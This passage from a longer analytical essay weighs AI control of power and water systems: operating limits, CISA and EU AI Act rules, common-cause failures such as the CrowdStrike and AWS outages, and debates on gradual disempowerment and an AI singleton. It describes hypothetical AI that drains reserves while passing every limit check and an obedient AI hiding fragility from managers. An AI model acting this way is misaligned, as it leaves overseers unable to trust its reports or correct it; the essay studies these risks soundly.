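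Lists of operating limits leave out some dangers. A model that runs a town's water pumps to save money might let the tank fall almost to its minimum every afternoon, when electricity is expensive. Every action would pass a check against the limits, but the tank would have no reserve if a large fire broke out then. An experienced operator might never have written a rule against this because no human would have run the tank that way.

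Relays are a last defence for the equipment, but they do not protect the supply. When a relay disconnects an overloaded line, the power moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. Much of the 2003 blackout spread this way. Even if independent relays protect a transformer from an AI's mistake, a city may still lose power.

Despite these gaps, the limits together would stop many of the mistakes that a badly trained model is likely to make, including the cost-saving plan for the two lines. They are weakest when the model, the checker and the operators all rely on the same wrong information about the grid, so spending on independent measurements may improve safety more than spending on a better model.

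### How this differs from nuclear command

| | Electricity and water | Nuclear warning and launch |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of feedback | Continuous for frequency and pressure; daily for forecasts | Plentiful for harmless detections; none for a real nuclear missile attack |
| Size of a single error | Usually small, but a cascade can cut off tens of millions | A mistaken launch could kill millions |
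| Reversibility | Crews can usually restore supply in hours or days | Nobody can recall a land-based missile |
| Adversary | Mostly weather and worn equipment, sometimes hackers | A hostile state is the reason the system exists |

Feedback is the biggest advantage. A dispatch program that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, and the operators soon find out how most of them turned out. By the rule of three used earlier for accidental launches, a year without a serious error would give 95% confidence that such errors happen less than about once in 35,000 decisions, which still allows about three a year. The year's data would also come mostly from ordinary days, because large grid disturbances are rare. An AI meant to manage emergencies would therefore have some of the same problems as one meant to recognise a nuclear attack.

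A utility can also start by giving a model control of one pumping station, with a full tank and an operator present, and extend the trial only if it goes well. An error at one station affects one district, unless many utilities have bought the same flawed model. A government can test a launch system in simulations, but it cannot run a small, harmless trial of nuclear retaliation.

Restoring power or clean water does not reverse all the harm from a failure. A patient may have died when a ventilator stopped, and people may already have drunk contaminated water. Large transformers can take a year or more to replace, so damage to several of them would be much worse than an ordinary blackout.

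The other advantages are worth less against a deliberate attacker. Years of good operation through bad weather are good evidence of how an AI copes with ordinary faults, but little evidence of how it would cope with someone who studies the model, waits for the coldest night of the year, and perhaps tries to cause many errors at once. The AI therefore also needs separate tests by people who are trying to deceive it.

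Electricity and water, the two services that Zweibelson's military professionals mentioned alongside nuclear weapons, therefore allow much more delegation than the weapons do. Using AI for forecasting and maintenance advice is easy to justify where utilities measure the results. Giving it limited control of slow equipment, such as pumps backed by a full tank, is reasonable after a staged trial. The case for replacing simple relays with learned models is much weaker, because relays already work fast enough and nobody would have time to intervene after an error.

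### The rules so far

In voluntary guidance published on 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners advise operators to learn how AI fails, consider whether an established technology would do the job, decide who is responsible for the AI, and plan for its failure. Their firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

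The agencies also tell operators to demand that suppliers disclose any AI in their products and let customers switch it off. Large utilities may manage this, but Stewart and colleagues note that small ones often lack the bargaining power to get a supplier to change a product, and may buy products with AI already built in. Stewart and colleagues also write that no widespread regulation covers AI in the US electric sector. General reliability standards, including the N-1 rule, still apply to the main transmission grid whatever software a company uses, but they do not specifically require anyone to test an AI model.

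The European Union has binding rules but has postponed them. Under its AI Act, an AI system is "high-risk" if its maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, and design for logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The National Law Review reports that these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

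Systems already in service before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private utility that installs a system in November 2027 could run it for years without meeting the new duties, which gives it a reason to buy early and avoid significant redesigns.

Much depends on what counts as a safety component. The amended law excludes AI that a company uses solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as efficiency, automation or convenience. But it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission's draft guidelines try to draw the line with examples, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* lists:

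| AI system | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor for a drinking-water network | High-risk |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | High-risk |
| Detection of anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | High-risk |
| Forecasts of electricity demand | Not high-risk |
| Warnings of possible outages, as one precaution among several | Not high-risk |
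| Forecasts of grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | Not high-risk |

The AI Act Service Desk accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect grid stability, but excludes such forecasts from the rules because their link to any harm is indirect. By that reasoning, the rules would not cover a bad day-ahead forecast even if it left a city short of power.

An AI version of FirstEnergy's alarm program might or might not count as high-risk. It would detect anomalies and support decisions about grid stability, which favors classifying it as high-risk, but it would do so by warning operators who decide for themselves how to respond, which weighs against that. The draft excludes outage warnings partly because a false warning does not cause an outage. In 2003, however, the damage came from the program's failure to issue warnings. Regulators could treat such a program as high-risk under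 the rule about systems whose failure endangers health and safety, and the European Commission says it may update its examples.

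## What happens when many services depend on one AI system

Utilities often buy from the same few suppliers, so a regulator who approves an AI controller for one waterworks may in effect be approving it for a hundred. Tests at one site can show how often the controller makes mistakes there, but not whether every site would fail at the same time.

### One flaw in a hundred places

Suppose that 100 utilities each run a controller with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the controllers fail independently, the chance that exactly *k* of them fail in a year is

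C(100, *k*) × 0.01<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.99<sup>100−*k*</sup>,

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* utilities out of 100. Adding this up for every *k* from 10 to 100 gives about one in 13 million. Now suppose that all the utilities run the same AI model, and that its 1% risk comes from a flaw that would affect every copy. The chance that all 100 fail together is then 1% a year. This is a common-cause failure, like the single flawed sensor that could save every submarine from a disarming attack.

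| Arrangement | At least one utility fails in a year | Ten or more fail | All 100 fail | Average failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent controllers | 63% | 1 in 13 million | practically never | 1 |
| Five independent models, each used by 20 utilities | 4.9% | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 |
| One model used by all | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1 |

The average failure rate is the same in every row, so a buyer who compares only averages would see no difference. A buyer who looks at past performance might even prefer the single model, because it has a 90% chance of going ten years without a failure, while the independent controllers would fail about ten times between them.

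The single model is worse because 100 simultaneous failures usually do more than 100 times the harm of one. A utility in trouble can borrow crews and spare parts from its neighbours, but not if they are in the same trouble. If the harm grew with the square of the number of utilities that failed together, the average yearly harm would be at most about 2 units with independent controllers, 21 with five models, and 100 with one. Five models would cause a large failure more often than one, but each failure would leave 80 utilities able to help.

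Even a small shared risk makes simultaneous failure much more likely. If only a tenth of each controller's 1% annual risk of failure came from a common flaw, the chance that all 100 would fail together would still be 0.1% a year. That is about 13,000 times the chance that at least ten of 100 independent controllers would fail in the same year. Counting suppliers is a poor way to measure independence, because five companies might sell products that all use the same underlying language model or run in the same data centre.

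### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The two best-documented recent failures of this kind are evidence about what happens when many services depend on the same software. Services could depend on a shared AI model in the same way, although no AI decision caused either failure.

CrowdStrike sells security software that many large organisations run on all their computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a routine update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then, the update had crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were wide because so many of these computers belonged to organisations that run critical services. A supplier's overall market share is therefore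 a poor measure of how much critical services depend on it.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new template for detecting attacks had 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. In testing, the last field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never looked for the missing value. Four earlier updates of the same type worked, but one of the updates of 19 July was the first to require a specific value in the 21st field. The program that checked updates before release wrongly assumed that all 21 values would be supplied, and customers' computers crashed when they tried to read the missing one.

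Withdrawing the update protected only the machines that had not yet received it. Microsoft published instructions for repairing the others by hand and deployed hundreds of engineers to help. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of its Windows installations online had reached more than 97% of the previous week's level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation. So an error that lasted little more than an hour took up to ten days to clear.

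CrowdStrike's product contains AI models, but the company describes the faulty content as "separate and distinct" from them. The models were better protected, because CrowdStrike released them in stages as part of its main software and let customers stay one or two versions behind. The faulty content was part of a rapid update, and those went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike now releases rapid updates in stages too, and lets customers decide when to install them. If it had sent the July update to 1% of the affected machines first and noticed the crashes before going further, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

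Staged releases would be less effective at catching many AI flaws than at catching computer crashes, which are obvious immediately. If a forecasting model had a flaw that appeared only in severe cold, a supplier could release it to ten utilities in May, see no problems, and have it in a hundred by September.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. On 19 October 2025, its data centres in northern Virginia lost contact with DynamoDB, a database on which many of its other services depend. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the automation that maintains the database's entries in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book.

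A program called the Planner regularly produced new lists of addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently installed them from separate locations. That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, another Enactor installed a much newer list, which the slow one then overwrote. The other Enactor's routine clean-up then deleted the list now in use because it was very old. This removed every address for the database in that region and left the automation unable to install a new list, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

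AWS ran three Enactors so that the system would keep working if one failed. All three had the same flaw, and it was dangerous only because AWS ran more than one Enactor.

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., 19 October | The database's addresses disappear |
| 12:38 a.m., 20 October | Engineers identify the DNS fault |
| 2:25 a.m. | They finish restoring the addresses |
| 2:25–5:28 a.m. | The system that manages servers is overwhelmed as it tries to reconnect to all of them |
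| 5:30 a.m.–2:09 p.m. | Some customers' connections fail after automatic health checks take working equipment out of service |
| 1:50 p.m. | New virtual servers start normally again |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |
| 4:05 a.m., 21 October | Engineers finish restoring the last data-analysis systems |

The original fault lasted just over two and a half hours, and its effects continued for almost twelve more. Some of the delay came from the recovery itself. The server-management system had so many machines to reconnect that attempts expired before it could finish them, and each expired attempt added to the queue. AWS admits that it had no established procedure for this. Later, engineers had to switch off an automatic safety feature that was removing healthy equipment.

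The failure also damaged tools that people needed to deal with it. AWS engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could continue the recovery. Customers couldn't open support cases for nearly three hours. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a related system sent it invalid data that locked them out. The failure also disrupted the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

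AWS describes all of this as a timing error in conventional automation. It disabled the faulty automation worldwide until it could be fixed, and planned to limit how much equipment a failed health check can remove at once. A similar limit on an AI that runs a grid or a water network would restrict the damage from a mistake, even if nobody had predicted it.

### How a failure spreads between services

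Amazon's services failed in sequence because they depended on one another, and electricity, communications and water do too.

| Service | What it needs from the others | What covers a short interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Communications to coordinate power plants and repair crews; water for steam and cooling at many plants | Utilities' own radio networks; water stored on site |
| Communications | Electricity for phone masts, exchanges and data centres; water to cool some data centres | Batteries, then diesel generators |
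| Water | Electricity for pumps and treatment; communications with remote pumping stations | Storage tanks; generators at some plants |

In the blackout of August 2003, Cleveland's main pumping stations lost power and parts of the city ran out of water. A long blackout also drains the batteries at phone masts, usually within hours. Generators last longer but need fuel deliveries, which are harder to arrange when phones and payment systems are down.

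After a grid collapse, most power plants need an outside supply of electricity for their pumps and fans before they can start. Operators therefore begin with a few plants that can start by themselves, often hydroelectric ones, and use them to start others. They have to reconnect customers gradually, because too much demand at once would cause another collapse. This requires constant communication between control rooms, plants and crews.

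A short delay at the beginning can therefore become a long one. Suppose crews need ten hours to restore a city's power while phones work, they work at a quarter of that speed without phones, and the phone batteries last eight hours. If the crews start immediately, they finish eight hours' worth of work before the phones fail and need another eight hours for the rest, for a total of 16. If they lose the first three hours working out that their control software is wrong, they finish only five hours' worth before the phones fail and need another 20 hours for the rest, for a total of 28. The three-hour delay makes the outage 12 hours longer, and a water tank that holds a day's supply runs dry before the power returns.

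If one AI model ran all three services, a flaw could stop them all at once. Batteries and tanks would run down together, and repair crews couldn't count on a working phone network while they fixed the grid. The AI would also need electricity and network connections, so it might be unavailable when operators wanted its help with the restart. A utility that plans to use AI for restoration therefore needs a copy with its own power supply, and a restart plan that works without the AI.

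### How switching off becomes too costly

A utility can become dependent on AI without deciding to. For example, a waterworks might install an AI controller and keep a full staff of operators in case it fails.

At first, the plant's human operators could take over from the AI within minutes. But the AI rarely fails, so they get little practice, and when the experienced operators retire, their replacements have never run the plant by hand. Managers then see that they are paying people who seem to do nothing, and reduce the number on each shift.

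Next, the services lose their manual equipment. Valves that nobody turns can seize, and an old control panel may need a part that no one makes any more. Since the panel hasn't been used in years, the managers remove it instead of paying for the repair.

Finally, the plant changes to suit the AI. The AI can run it safely with smaller water reserves than a person would need, so the town postpones building a new tank. After that, even a well-trained operator with a working control panel might not be able to keep the water flowing without the AI.

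Every step saves money, and the AI has not resisted anything. But switching it off has become more expensive, so the managers need to be surer that something is wrong before they do it. If leaving a flawed system on would do harm *H*, and switching it off would cost *C*, they should switch it off when the chance of a flaw is greater than *C* ÷ *H*. Suppose that *H* is $200 million. In the first year, switching off costs $1 million, so a 0.5% chance of a flaw is enough to justify it. Ten years later it costs $50 million, and the threshold is 25%. By then, a manager who leaves a doubtful system running may be making a reasonable choice, given how expensive earlier choices have made it to switch off.

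AWS could disable its address automation worldwide because it still had another way to keep the addresses up to date. Regular shifts without the AI would show whether a utility has a working fallback, since they would reveal problems such as a seized valve or a missing panel while the AI could still take over.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

The same process might happen to a whole society. In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call it gradual disempowerment and argue that small improvements in AI could cause humanity to lose its influence even if no AI ever tried to take over.

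One argument starts from why economies and governments serve people. People influence these institutions directly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because a government needs workers to tax and officials to carry out its orders, and a company needs employees. If AI did this work more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people wanted. Losses of income and political influence could reinforce each other, since people who no longer earned wages would have less to spend and less leverage over politicians, who might then do less to protect them.

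Essential services are a good example of the second kind of influence. Power-station workers can strike, and a government that wanted to cut off power to a rebellious city would need some of them to cooperate. If an AI ran the grid, the government would not need them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also describes three ways, distinguished by Bales, that AI could disempower people: by exercising power over them, by leaving them unable to get what they need, or by playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. A town that can no longer run its own waterworks is disempowered in the second way, whether or not anyone intended it.

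Competition makes this harder to resist, as it does when armed forces automate. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that countries might benefit from insisting that their adversaries keep humans in control, because a fully autonomous force with no human compassion could be more dangerous than one run by human officers.

Critics have questioned most steps of the argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, accepts that most people might lose influence but doubts that everyone would, because somebody would still own the AI systems and receive the income from them. Unless the systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their owners did not share, it is hard to see how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would lose their power. The notes give a rough guess that a world in which all humans lose influence to well-aligned AI is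 about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a strong objection to the claim about humanity as a whole, but it does not remove the risk to a town whose water supply depends on an AI system controlled by a few executives.

The notes also argue that people could deal with a gradual problem as it appeared, with help from AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as protest and political conflict. The outages partly support him, since both companies changed their systems within weeks. But those failures were impossible to miss, whereas operators lose their skills without any such event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes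 gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken a society until one critical event causes a catastrophe.

People might also prefer not to hear about problems. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter doubts that an AI designed to satisfy people's preferences would make them any wiser. If a manager doesn't want to hear that the waterworks has become fragile, an obedient AI may not bring it up. Others reply that people who listen to good advice would keep their influence. A co-author of the paper adds that gradual disempowerment matters partly because it could make a deliberate takeover more likely.

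A different objection is that handing decisions to AI may be good for people. The notes on the Alignment Forum point out that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and argue that refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. This seems right for a water supply, since residents care about having safe water and few want to set the pump speeds. They keep control in this sense if they can test the water independently and replace whoever runs the plant when the water fails the test. A town that has lost its manual equipment and has only one possible supplier can still test its water, but it can't replace the operator.

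### One operator for everything

Many competing companies could bring about the same dependence without a singleton. An AI singleton that ran essential services directly would also leave no outsiders who might notice or repair an error.

When 100 utilities are run separately, an unusual decision stands out. If 99 build up reserves before a cold spell, somebody is likely to ask why the last one hasn't. If a single AI decides for all 100, there are no other utilities' decisions to compare with. When one separately run utility fails, unaffected neighbours can send crews, and a regulator can dismiss a bad operator. Nobody would have the authority to dismiss an AI singleton. It could still detect and correct many of its own mistakes, but not those its checking programs also made.

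The danger comes from concentrating the operation of services, which a singleton would have the power to do but might not choose.

A single coordinator would also have advantages. It could decide in advance which power plants to restart first and which phone masts should get the limited diesel. It might keep larger reserves than private companies do, because a company pays the full cost of a spare transformer but bears only part of the harm from a blackout. It could also share spares among utilities, so that fewer were needed. If each of the 100 utilities had a 1% chance each year of needing a new transformer, independently of the others, a common stock of five would run short only about once in 1,900 years. Without sharing, each utility would need its own spare, or 100 in total.

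But that saving depends on the failures being independent. If one flawed model damaged transformers everywhere, five spares would be almost useless, while 100 separate spares would be enough. If a coordinator pooled reserves and also ran every utility on the same software, the shared software would remove the independence that pooling depends on.

An AI singleton could protect against a flaw in any one controller by using different models in different regions and leaving some plants under human operators. It might find this easier than a market would, since it could require diversity where competing utilities would all choose the cheapest supplier. Diversity would not protect against a mistake in the singleton's own instructions, because five different controllers that received the same bad plan might all carry it out, just as Amazon's three Enactors all took their lists from one Planner.

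Local plants would therefore need to be able to reject an instruction that their own instruments showed to be dangerous, and to keep running if the coordinator stopped working. A singleton could allow this without giving up its dominance, since a town's ability to pump its own water would not threaten it. But residents could not force it to do so. Utilities can get much of the benefit of coordination without a singleton. They can pool spare transformers under contract and agree in advance on the order of a restart, while each keeps its own controller and the right to switch it off.
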